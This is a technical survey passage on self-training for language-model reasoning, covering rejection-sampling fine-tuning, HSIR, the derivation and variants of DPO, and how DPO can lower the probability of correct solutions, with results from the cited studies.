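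### Many samples, but different ones

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, called their version rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then sampled 100 solutions per problem from each model. A program discarded solutions with wrong answers or miscalculated equations. The equation check would catch the pencil solution, whose two mistakes cancel out.

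The program then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. It treated 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different, because a model has to learn that the order can change. When several solutions shared a list, it favoured the one whose wording differed most from the others it had kept. Yuan and colleagues added the selected solutions to the human solutions and fine-tuned the original model once.

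| Model | Correct solutions per 100 samples | Distinct solutions among them | Accuracy with human solutions only | Accuracy after RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 53.3 | 5.25 | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 62.5 | 5.26 | 43.0% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA 33B | 88.7 | 2.78 | 54.6% | 54.5% |

The largest model, with 33 billion parameters, produced the most correct solutions but did not improve when trained on them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying the model had largely memorised the human solutions and kept reproducing them. Training on solutions pooled from four smaller models, about 13 distinct ones per problem, raised its accuracy to 56.5% and that of the 7-billion-parameter model to 49.3%. Pooling is no longer strictly self-training, but it suggests that the largest model could still learn from varied solutions it was not generating.

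Sampling more solutions per problem soon brought only small gains. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 39.0% with three samples per problem and 41.7% with 100. Removing duplicates cut the training set from about 400,000 solutions to 47,000 and improved results for three of the four models. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which reached 43.6% with the duplicates left in.

### Restarting or continuing

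ReST-EM repeats the round, restarting fine-tuning from the original model each time. Singh and colleagues ran it on PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023, with 32 samples per problem for MATH and 64 for APPS, a set of programming problems. The method raised accuracy on MATH by about 6 points for both a smaller and a larger model.

Repeating the round of sampling and fine-tuning helped on MATH. Accuracy reached 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On APPS, which has about a third as many training problems, test accuracy fell in the second round while training accuracy kept rising, a sign of overfitting.

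Singh and colleagues also tested whether the gains came only from having more solutions than the human data offered. They trained one model on a single human solution to each of about 5,000 MATH problems, and another on a single model-written solution to each. The model-written solutions gave better results. They hypothesise, plausibly, that this is because a model's own solutions are closer to what it already tends to write.

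Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) designed *RAFT* for rewards that can take any value, such as a trained model's score for a chatbot reply. In each round, the current model writes several replies to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scores them, and the current model is fine-tuned on the best reply to each prompt. The process repeats with new prompts until the reward stops rising. Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on dialogue and image generation, not on reasoning.

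RAFT's original rule always keeps a reply, even when all of them are poor. If all eight solutions to a mathematics problem were wrong, the rule would still keep one, so reasoning versions of RAFT keep only correct solutions. Xiong and colleagues found in 2025 that this approach came close to GRPO on mathematics, although the model's entropy fell faster.

The choice between restarting and continuing affects how well the model does on other tasks. When Singh and colleagues compared the two on programming, accuracy on APPS was similar, but the restarted models did much better on HumanEval, which was not in their training data. Restarting limits how far a model can drift, but the model must relearn everything from that round's samples.

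### What imitation leaves out

Easy problems dominate the training data even when a model gets many attempts at each problem. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) sampled ten solutions to each of about 8,300 training problems from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Even their strongest model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, failed all ten times on more than 500 of them. Random guessing among four options would fail ten times in a row only about 6% of the time, so on most of these problems the model probably tended to give a particular wrong answer, which more sampling of the same kind would be slow to fix.

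Fine-tuning only on correct solutions discards the information in the wrong ones. Even if a model makes the same mistake in half its attempts, the training set contains no examples of it.

Imitation can even make a mistake more common, because correct and wrong solutions often share a beginning. Six of the eight pencil solutions start by correctly computing 14 × 12 = 168. Of those six, two reach the right answer and two mistakenly subtract 23, so each outcome has a probability of about 0.25. Suppose training on the correct solutions raises the probability of the shared opening from 0.75 to 0.95. Suppose also that, after this opening, the probability of the correct continuation rises from 0.33 to 0.40 and that of the mistaken one falls from 0.33 to 0.30. The pass rate rises to 0.38, but the probability of the mistake also rises, from 0.25 to about 0.29. The numbers are invented, so they show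 only that the effect is possible, not how common it is. Methods that train on wrong solutions can lower the probability of the mistaken continuation directly.

According to *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, training only on successes often harms calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

### Cutting failed solutions at the right answer

Zhong and colleagues' method, HSIR, tries to recover training data from failed solutions. They noticed that a model sometimes reaches the correct answer during a long solution, then abandons it. HSIR searches each failed solution for a step that states the known answer, in a phrase such as "the answer is D". It cuts the text there, inserts the markers that end the reasoning and begin the final answer, and has the model write the final answer five times. It adds the attempts that give the correct answer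 to the training set. Since the model writes only the ending, this took about a quarter of the time needed to generate full solutions.

Among the MedQA problems with no correct solution in ten attempts, nearly 70% had at least one failed solution that HSIR could cut this way. HSIR skips the rest, so some problems still have no training data.

### Filtering repetitive reasoning

HSIR also addresses a second problem, the repetition within many correct solutions. In a preliminary test, Zhong and colleagues measured the share of steps in each solution that differed in meaning from earlier steps. A model trained on the most repetitive correct solution to each problem was less accurate and wrote longer answers than one trained on randomly chosen correct solutions. Training on the shortest solutions made answers shorter but reduced accuracy.

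For the full method they replaced this measure with a diversity score computed inside the model. At a layer halfway through the network, the model represents each of a solution's $m$ tokens as a list of numbers. The eigenvalues $\lambda_u$ of the covariance matrix of these lists measure how much they vary in independent directions. The score is

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{u=1}^{m} a_u \log\lambda_u$$

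where the weights $a_u$ come from how much attention the model pays to each token, and sum to 1. Repeated steps have similar representations, which make many eigenvalues small and the score low. HSIR subtracts the average score of the correct solutions to the same problem, divides by their standard deviation and discards solutions below −0.5. On a question about malnutrition, a solution that considered each option once scored 1.32. Another that kept restating the same choice scored −0.83.

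The attention weights are hard to justify, because an eigenvalue describes the whole set of tokens, not any one of them. Removing the weights also made little difference, lowering accuracy on MedQA only from 45.33% to 45.20%. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, that consecutive steps in a mathematical derivation can look alike yet all be necessary.

### How much HSIR gained

Before self-training, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so a stronger model supplied the initial style of reasoning. The table gives results after three rounds of self-training, averaged over three sizes of Qwen2.5 and over MedQA and GSM8K. Changes are relative to the initially fine-tuned models.

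| Method | Average accuracy | Change in accuracy | Change in output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 64.8% | +2.4 points | −16.1% |
| ReST-EM | 69.7% | +7.3 points | −27.5% |
| HSIR with fine-tuning | 71.3% | +8.9 points | −41.7% |
| HSIR with DPO | 73.4% | +10.9 points | −42.4% |

HSIR's largest gains, 10.9 points with 42.4% fewer output tokens, come from the variant that trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. An existing DPO method without HSIR's changes gained 5.6 points. For training on correct solutions alone, the fairer comparison is with ReST-EM, which HSIR beat by 1.6 points with much shorter answers and about 39,000 training solutions instead of 54,000.

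Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from the resampling. After one round with the smallest model on MedQA, ReST-EM reached 41.6%. Adding only the resampling raised this to 44.5%, adding only the diversity filter raised it to 42.7%, and adding both raised it to 45.3%. A simple filter that removed unusually long solutions reached 42.4%. With 1,273 test questions, the standard error of each figure is about 1.4 points, so this test can't show which of the two filters is better.

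### What the model learns from a cut solution

When STaR gives a hint, the model sees the known answer while it reasons, so it can write towards that answer. HSIR doesn't show the model the answer and uses it only to decide where the text stops. This makes the model less likely to invent a justification, but it can turn a lucky guess into a training example, especially on multiple-choice questions.

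In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the correct option is D, but the model's failed solution confuses the options, suggests that "perhaps the answer is D" and then settles on C. HSIR cuts the text after the suggestion and keeps the result as a correct solution, even though the remaining reasoning supports D no better than C. A model trained on it is trained to stop at a guess, and at test time there is no known answer to show which guess to stop at.

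There is some evidence that the models learned more than when to stop. The test questions came without answers, and accuracy still rose on both benchmarks. In the same experiment on the smallest model, a version that used the known answer to guide new attempts, much like STaR's hints, did no better than ReST-EM on MedQA, while cutting failed solutions did better. The DPO variant, trained on MedQA with the 7-billion-parameter model, also improved on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 28.8% in its first round to 34.6% in its third. However, GPQA is also multiple-choice, and random guessing among its four options would score 25%.

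Zhong and colleagues also replaced the known answers with majority votes. The average gain after one round of fine-tuning fell only from 6.7 points to 6.1, so the method can work without reference answers. But it still chooses the cutting point in the same way, and the experiments measured accuracy and length, not whether the reasoning before the cut is sound. Grading that reasoning, as Wen and colleagues did for reinforcement learning, would show how many of the recovered solutions are worth imitating.

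## Direct preference optimisation on pairs of whole solutions

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the wrong solutions that rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards. It trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human preferences, such as which of two summaries a person likes better. The usual procedure at the time trained a reward model on people's choices, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score under that reward model. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss.

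### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation has four steps. It starts from the reinforcement-learning objective of maximising the average reward $r$ minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second step finds the best policy. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where

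$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each solution's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. If correct solutions to the pencil problem earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a reference pass rate of 0.25 becomes 0.48 when $\beta$ is 1, and more than 0.999 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

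Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. The third step rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last step brings in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. It assumes that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both solutions answer the same problem, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices gives the DPO loss:

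$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\right], \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the chosen solution's log-probability margin over the rejected one under the policy, minus the same margin under the reference model. Computing the loss requires only the log-probabilities of two fixed texts under these two models, so training needs no separate reward model and no new samples.

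### The gradient and the role of beta

Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen solution up and that of the rejected one down, with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so $\Delta$ starts at 0 and the weight at $\beta/2$. As $\Delta$ grows, the weight shrinks towards zero, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model degenerate.

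A smaller $\beta$ lets the gap $\Delta$ between the two solutions grow larger before the update becomes small. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ falls to 0.05 when $\Delta$ is about 2.9 if $\beta$ is 1, but only when $\Delta$ is about 29 if $\beta$ is 0.1. A gap of 29 multiplies the ratio of the two solutions' probabilities by about four trillion, but if each solution has 500 tokens, it requires an average change of only 0.03 in each token's log-probability.

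### When a checker supplies the labels

The Bradley–Terry model suits judgements on which people differ. If 73% of people prefer one summary to another, a reward difference of 1 explains their choices and minimises the loss. But an answer checker always marks the correct solution as chosen. No finite reward difference gives a probability of 1, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The Bradley–Terry model then no longer describes how the labels are produced, and DPO amounts to training a classifier to separate correct solutions from wrong ones.

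As a result, $\beta$ no longer fixes where training should end. In the pencil example, the best policy for a reward of 0 or 1 has a pass rate of 0.48, but DPO on checked pairs does not optimise for that policy. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on $\beta$. Human preference data can have a milder form of the same problem, because a single label on a pair does not show whether other people would have disagreed.

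The loss also depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions, measured relative to the reference model, so it falls whether the chosen solution becomes more probable or the rejected one becomes less probable. In practice, plain DPO often lowers the probability of both.

### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

Repeated rounds of DPO had improved models' general instruction-following but had done little for reasoning when Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied the method to problems with checkable answers. They trained Llama-2-70B-chat on the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. One round went as follows:

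1. Sample 30 solutions to each problem from the current model and compare their final answers with the reference answer.
2. Add the human-written solution to the correct ones, so that every problem has at least one.
3. Form 10 pairs per problem by going through the correct and wrong solutions in parallel, returning to the start of either list when it runs out.
4. Drop problems with no wrong solutions, along with pairs that are too long. This leaves 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
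5. Train the current model on the pairs, using a frozen copy of it from the start of the round as the reference model.

In the pencil problem, adding a human solution would give three correct solutions and six wrong ones. Of the ten pairs made by going through the two lists in parallel, six would be different and four would repeat earlier pairs.

The loss adds a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term for the chosen solution, divided by its length in tokens:

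$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Pang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1. At the start of a round, DPO raises the log-probability of each token in the chosen solution with a weight of 0.05, and the NLL term adds 0.01 if the solution has 100 tokens. The DPO weight shrinks as $\Delta$ grows, while the NLL weight stays constant, so at this length the NLL term becomes the stronger of the two once $\Delta$ exceeds about 22.

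The reference model changes every round, so $\beta$ limits only how far the policy moves within each round. Over several rounds, the policy can drift further from the original model. Pang and colleagues also raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in the third and fourth rounds, hoping to keep generating enough wrong solutions.

Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6% over four rounds. The method also worked on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH.

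| Benchmark | Before training | Fine-tuning on chosen solutions | Plain DPO, one round | DPO with NLL, one round | DPO with NLL, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 65.2% | 61.8% | 73.1% | 81.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| MATH | 12.5% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 17.7% | 20.8% |

Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions is equivalent to one round of STaR. On GSM8K, neither that nor plain DPO came close to the combined loss. Applying plain DPO after fine-tuning didn't help either, reaching only 60.3%, so the NLL term has to act while the model is learning from the pairs. Fine-tuning alone may have fallen short because, in Pang and colleagues' measurements, it raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones, as can happen when correct and wrong solutions share an opening. The combined loss raised the probability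 of the chosen solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones.

The NLL term helped less on the other two benchmarks, adding 5 points on MATH and only 2 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 11 on GSM8K. On ARC-Challenge, plain DPO already beat imitation. On MATH, the combined loss beat imitation by less than a point in its first round, so the wrong solutions added little there. Wrong solutions became scarce on ARC-Challenge, and the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third.

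To test whether the later rounds helped only by supplying more data, Pang and colleagues trained for a single round on twice as many pairs. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. Doubling the data for the STaR round raised its accuracy from 65.2% to 66.9%. But the extra pairs came from forming more pairs per problem, and new pairings of the same solutions add little information. A second round both samples new solutions and uses a better model, so the test doesn't separate the effects of the two. The last round's gain of half a point is too small to distinguish from sampling noise, since the standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions is about 1.1 points.

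GSM8K has since been saturated. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B scored 84.3% before any additional training, although it is about one fortieth the size of the model Pang and colleagues used. The accuracy that Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization reached is therefore of historical interest, but its comparison of losses on the same pairs is still informative.

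### Choosing the wrong solution

Pairing correct and wrong solutions at random is simple, but the paired solutions may differ in more than correctness, such as in length. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that two models' wrong solutions to MATH problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens and their correct ones fewer than 3,000. Harder problems lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes, so the difference in length between correct and wrong solutions to the same problem is probably smaller than these averages suggest.

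DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, so a solution's length affects the loss. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that this distorts the comparison whenever the two solutions differ in length. If the rejected solution is long, a small fall in the probability of each token can produce most of the gap between the two sums. The model may then learn to avoid long solutions as much as wrong ones.

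Some rules deliberately choose pairs by length. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) describes one that pairs the shortest correct solution of at least 100 tokens with the longest wrong one, and another that pairs the longest correct solution with the shortest wrong one. *InfiAlign* (2025) also selects the longest wrong solutions from the model being trained, but takes the preferred solutions from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1. The solutions in each pair therefore come from different models as well as differing in correctness, and the method is only partly self-training.

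Hard negatives are wrong solutions that come close to being right. One of the wrong pencil solutions has a sound plan but computes 23 × 5 as 105 and answers 63. It is a harder negative than the one that adds 115 to 168 and answers 283. If the harder negative opens with the same words as the chosen solution, the gradients of the two solutions cancel exactly on those words, and only the text from the point where they diverge contributes to the update.

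Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, use a verifier to choose wrong solutions for DPO pairs. The verifier compares each step with a reference solution and gives six scores, which cover problems such as missing steps, contradictions and arithmetic errors. They select wrong solutions that the model wrote confidently and that contain structural or logical faults, then give some pairs more weight in the DPO loss. They report that this beat DPO on randomly chosen pairs for three models with about 1.5 billion parameters, on both GSM8K and MATH.

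The weighting partly works against the selection. A solution's weight is

$$w = \text{wrongness} + (1 - c) + \frac{\text{perplexity}}{100}$$

where $c$ measures the model's confidence in the final answer and perplexity measures how improbable the model finds the whole text. The method selects negatives for high confidence, but the formula gives more weight to those with low confidence. The verifier also needs worked reference solutions, not just answers.

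### Preferring one correct solution to another

When all of a model's solutions to a problem are correct, a checker cannot rank them, but some may still be clearer or shorter than others. For example, training the model to prefer a shorter correct solution to a longer correct one teaches it to be brief without requiring a wrong solution for the pair.

Hiss and colleagues tested whether such pairs could improve accuracy. They took the 2,302 GSM8K training problems that Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved in all of its sampled attempts, ranked the solutions to each, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the best to the worst. The base model, which had not been instruction-tuned, scored 67.8% on the test set before DPO.

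| How the solutions were ranked | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|
| At random | 67.7% |
| By the model itself | 69.3% |
| By how certain the model was of each token | 71.2% |
| By a stronger model, Qwen3-30B | 75.5% |

Fine-tuning on correct solutions to these problems reached 68.1%. Training on pairs ranked by the stronger model did much better, even though every solution in the pairs was correct. Random pairs added nothing, so the gain came from the judge's preferences. A model judging its own solutions was a poor substitute, and its rankings disagreed with the stronger judge's slightly more often than they agreed.

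The gains largely disappeared when Hiss and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. Training on pairs ranked by the stronger judge raised its accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.4%, while pairs of correct and wrong solutions to harder problems raised it to 85.0%. Ranking by certainty reduced it to 82.1%. Instruction training already makes a model more certain of its tokens, and Hiss and colleagues suggest that training it to be even more certain goes too far.

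### Graded pairs and choice of strategy

If solutions are labelled only correct or incorrect, one with a single arithmetic slip gets the same label as one that makes no sense. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) replaces this label with a score $U$ between 0 and 1, which a 7-billion-parameter judge model assigns based on correctness, efficiency and coherence. A solution with sound reasoning and a small slip might get 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.2.

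CU-DPO asks the model to solve each problem in eight ways, such as working backwards, using algebra or checking each step. The first phase trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring of the eight solutions to each of the other seven. This gives 3,150 pairs from 450 problems and teaches the model which strategy suits which problem. For the second phase, the model tries to repair solutions that score below 0.4, and the method keeps a repair only if it raises the score. The model then trains on pairs of better and worse solutions that use the same strategy, so that the choice of strategy doesn't affect the comparison.

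The published counts don't fit that description of the second phase. Of its 2,680 pairs, 1,989 consist of two original solutions. Each strategy produced only one original solution per problem, so those pairs must compare different strategies.

Mohsin and colleagues' theory also doesn't match how they label their pairs. They prove that, at the minimum of the DPO loss, differences in implicit reward (the log-ratio to the reference model times $\beta$) equal differences in score. The proof assumes that the higher-scoring solution is preferred with probability $\sigma(U_w - U_l)$, which is at most 0.73 because scores lie between 0 and 1. But they always mark the higher-scoring solution as chosen, so the loss does not have its minimum at that point, just as with checked answers. Even so, the trained model's implicit rewards followed the scores closely, with a straight line explaining 97% of the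 variation.

On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.2% before training, 65.3% after ordinary DPO and 69.8% after CU-DPO. A majority vote among eight samples from the untrained model scored 68.9%, but used eight times as much computation per question. Each test set had only 150 problems, so these figures have a standard error of about 4 points. However, Mohsin and colleagues tried CU-DPO on seven models, and it improved all of them on all three main benchmarks. CU-DPO also differs from ordinary DPO in its strategies, repairs and phases, so the gains can't be attributed to graded scoring alone. With only a quarter of the second-phase data, ordinary DPO was slightly better than CU-DPO at ranking unseen pairs.

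In *INSPIRE*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) also start by training the model's choice of approach. They wanted models to test mathematical statements by constructing examples and counterexamples, which the models seldom did well. A judge scores each solution separately for method, reasoning and correctness. In the first stage, the preferred solution in each pair must have the higher method score, whether or not its answer is correct. In the second stage, most pairs contain a correct solution and a wrong one, and the correct one is preferred. In other pairs, both solutions are correct and the better reasoned one is preferred.

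To obtain enough good examples, Wang and colleagues gave the model a reference solution to rewrite in its own words, much as STaR gives the model the answer as a hint. On a benchmark of such problems, the share of solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model used examples rose from 75% to 85%. The share of solutions whose examples all matched the reference rose only from 14% to 17%, although an example can be valid without matching.

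### Which differences carry the learning

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, studied what a model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected solutions in a pair. They trained Nemotron-8B, which was already strong at mathematics, on solutions written by other models. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen solution and a weaker 3-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one, with no check on the answers. DPO on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B about as much as DPO on checked pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone made Nemotron-8B worse, so the contrast between two mediocre solutions can help a model even when imitating the chosen one does not.

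Using stronger models to generate the chosen solution in each pair made little further difference in mathematics but steadily improved results on science questions and programming. A judge also rated, on a five-point scale, how well each step in a solution followed from the one before. The average gap between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 to 2.08 as stronger models were used.

Lee and colleagues then varied the correctness of the solutions, using a single 4-billion-parameter model to write both solutions in each pair. Before this preference training, Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1% on mathematics. Training it to prefer correct solutions to wrong ones raised the average to 73.0%, and training it to prefer one wrong solution to another raised it to 71.9%. Training it to prefer wrong solutions to correct ones also raised the average, to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Lee and colleagues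 conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than from the answer.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Correct solutions are probably better reasoned on average, so training a model to prefer wrong ones should also teach it to prefer worse reasoning. If training helps in either direction, part of the gain must come from something the two have in common, such as exposure to another model's solutions, or from chance. Preferring correct solutions beat the alternatives by about a point at most.

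Their last experiment is better evidence that quality matters. They rated 16,500 pairs on five aspects of reasoning and found that training on only the 5,000 with the largest rating gaps worked about as well as training on the full set, scoring within 0.65 points of the full set's 60% on hard mathematics. Step coherence, meaning how well each step followed from the last, was the most reliable criterion for choosing pairs. The main comparison is with all 16,500 pairs, not with 5,000 chosen at random, so some of the saving may only show that the full set was larger than necessary.

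In self-training, one model usually generates both solutions in a pair, so researchers can't increase the difference in coherence by taking the chosen solution from a stronger source. They can still sample many solutions and keep the pairs with the largest difference, if the judge is accurate enough to detect it.

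## Falling probability of correct solutions and the variants of the DPO loss

DPO can make correct solutions less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities. Suppose a correct solution starts with a log-probability of −40 and a wrong one with −42, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is 0.693. After some training, the log-probabilities are −45 and −70. The gap has grown by $\Delta = 23$, from 2 to 25. The loss has fallen to about 0.096, even though the correct solution is now about 148 times less likely.

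The loss would be the same if the log-probabilities had moved to −35 and −60, even though the correct solution would then be 148 times more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which driving the rejected output's probability to zero minimises the loss regardless of the chosen output's probability.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen outputs while the loss also falls. Plain DPO had this effect in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, especially when the model had first been fine-tuned on the chosen solutions. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports a milder version in reasoning training, where the probability of the chosen solutions stopped rising while that of the rejected ones fell sharply. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability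 of chosen outputs also fell on test data.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible texts sum to 1, so when both solutions in a pair become less likely, other texts must become more likely. Losing one correct solution barely affects the pass rate, which can hold steady or rise if the probability moves to other correct solutions. Razin and colleagues would call this benign displacement, and they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse outputs.

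They showed both kinds by training models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

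The way a model scores tokens helps explain the second result. The model compares its internal representation of the text so far with a vector for each possible next token. DPO moves that representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so the subtraction cancels much of that shared meaning and leaves a direction that can favour "Yes".

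It is harder to trace where the lost probability goes for full-length solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of every output except the one that was already most likely. If that output is correct, squeezing could raise the pass rate but reduce variety. If it is wrong, training would reinforce the model's most common mistake.

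### Why correct solutions lose probability

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, trace the problem to pairs that differ in only a few tokens. For example, a correct solution might contain "23 × 5 = 115, so" and a wrong one "23 × 5 = 105, so". The gradients cancel on the identical text before the differing numbers. At those numbers, DPO raises the probability of 115 and lowers that of 105, as intended.

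When a correct and an incorrect solution differ in a number but share the text after it, the shared text can make the correct solution less likely. A gradient step changes a token's score by an amount proportional to one minus the token's probability. If the model gives "so" a probability of 0.9 after the correct number and 0.8 after the wrong one, the downward push after the wrong number is twice the upward push after the correct one (0.2 against 0.1). The model represents the two contexts almost identically, so both pushes act on nearly the same features, and "so" becomes less likely after either number. Over a long shared ending, these decreases can outweigh the increase in the probability of the correct number.

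*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Choi et al., 2025) found signs of this conflict in real mathematical solutions. The updates from correct and wrong solutions opposed each other much more strongly on MATH than on film reviews or chatbot replies. The gradients from wrong solutions were also consistently larger, so they tended to dominate the combined update.

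Razin and colleagues explain displacement by the similarity of internal representations, not of wording. Let $h^w_k$ be the model's representation of the problem and the chosen output just before token $k$, and $h^l_k$ the same for the rejected output. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^w_k,\; \sum_{k} h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^w_k \Big\|^2$$

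The first term is large when the two outputs have similar representations, and the second subtracts the chosen output's similarity to itself. Razin and colleagues derived the score from a simplified model of training that treats the representations as free parameters. They tested it by training on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot preferences, with scores that differed from group to group. As predicted, the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen outputs lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen outputs became more likely.

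Edit distance, the measure *Smaug* suggested, did not predict displacement in the same test, which is evidence against it as a general explanation. But the test used chatbot data, where replies seldom differ by only a few tokens, so it is weaker evidence about near-identical mathematical solutions.

The CHES score also depends on length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the products between individual representations were positive. If they all had the same positive value $c$, the score would be

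$$c\,|y_w|\,(|y_l| - |y_w|)$$

which is positive whenever the rejected output is longer. Wrong solutions are often longer than correct ones, so pairs from self-training may be especially prone to displacement. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports a related result, that reasoning declined under both DPO and SimPO, a variant described below, when the chosen solutions were the shorter ones.

### A model that learned to refuse less

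Displacement can reverse the intended effect of training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chatbots refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two replies to each request. When only one was a refusal, they marked it as chosen. For more than 70% of requests, both were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one.

After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, because reducing the probability of one refusal also reduced the probability of similar ones. Adding an NLL term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals more.

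Pairs of one correct and one wrong solution are less prone to this failure, since the two always end in different answers. The closer parallel in reasoning is a pair of two correct solutions, where lowering the probability of the rejected one could also make other correct solutions less likely.

### Learning rate and the source of the samples

Displacement doesn't always require a new loss. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* that DPO with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ ruined a model's reasoning within a few steps. DPO improved reasoning when they used a rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ or $4 \times 10^{-7}$ and fresh samples from the model being trained.

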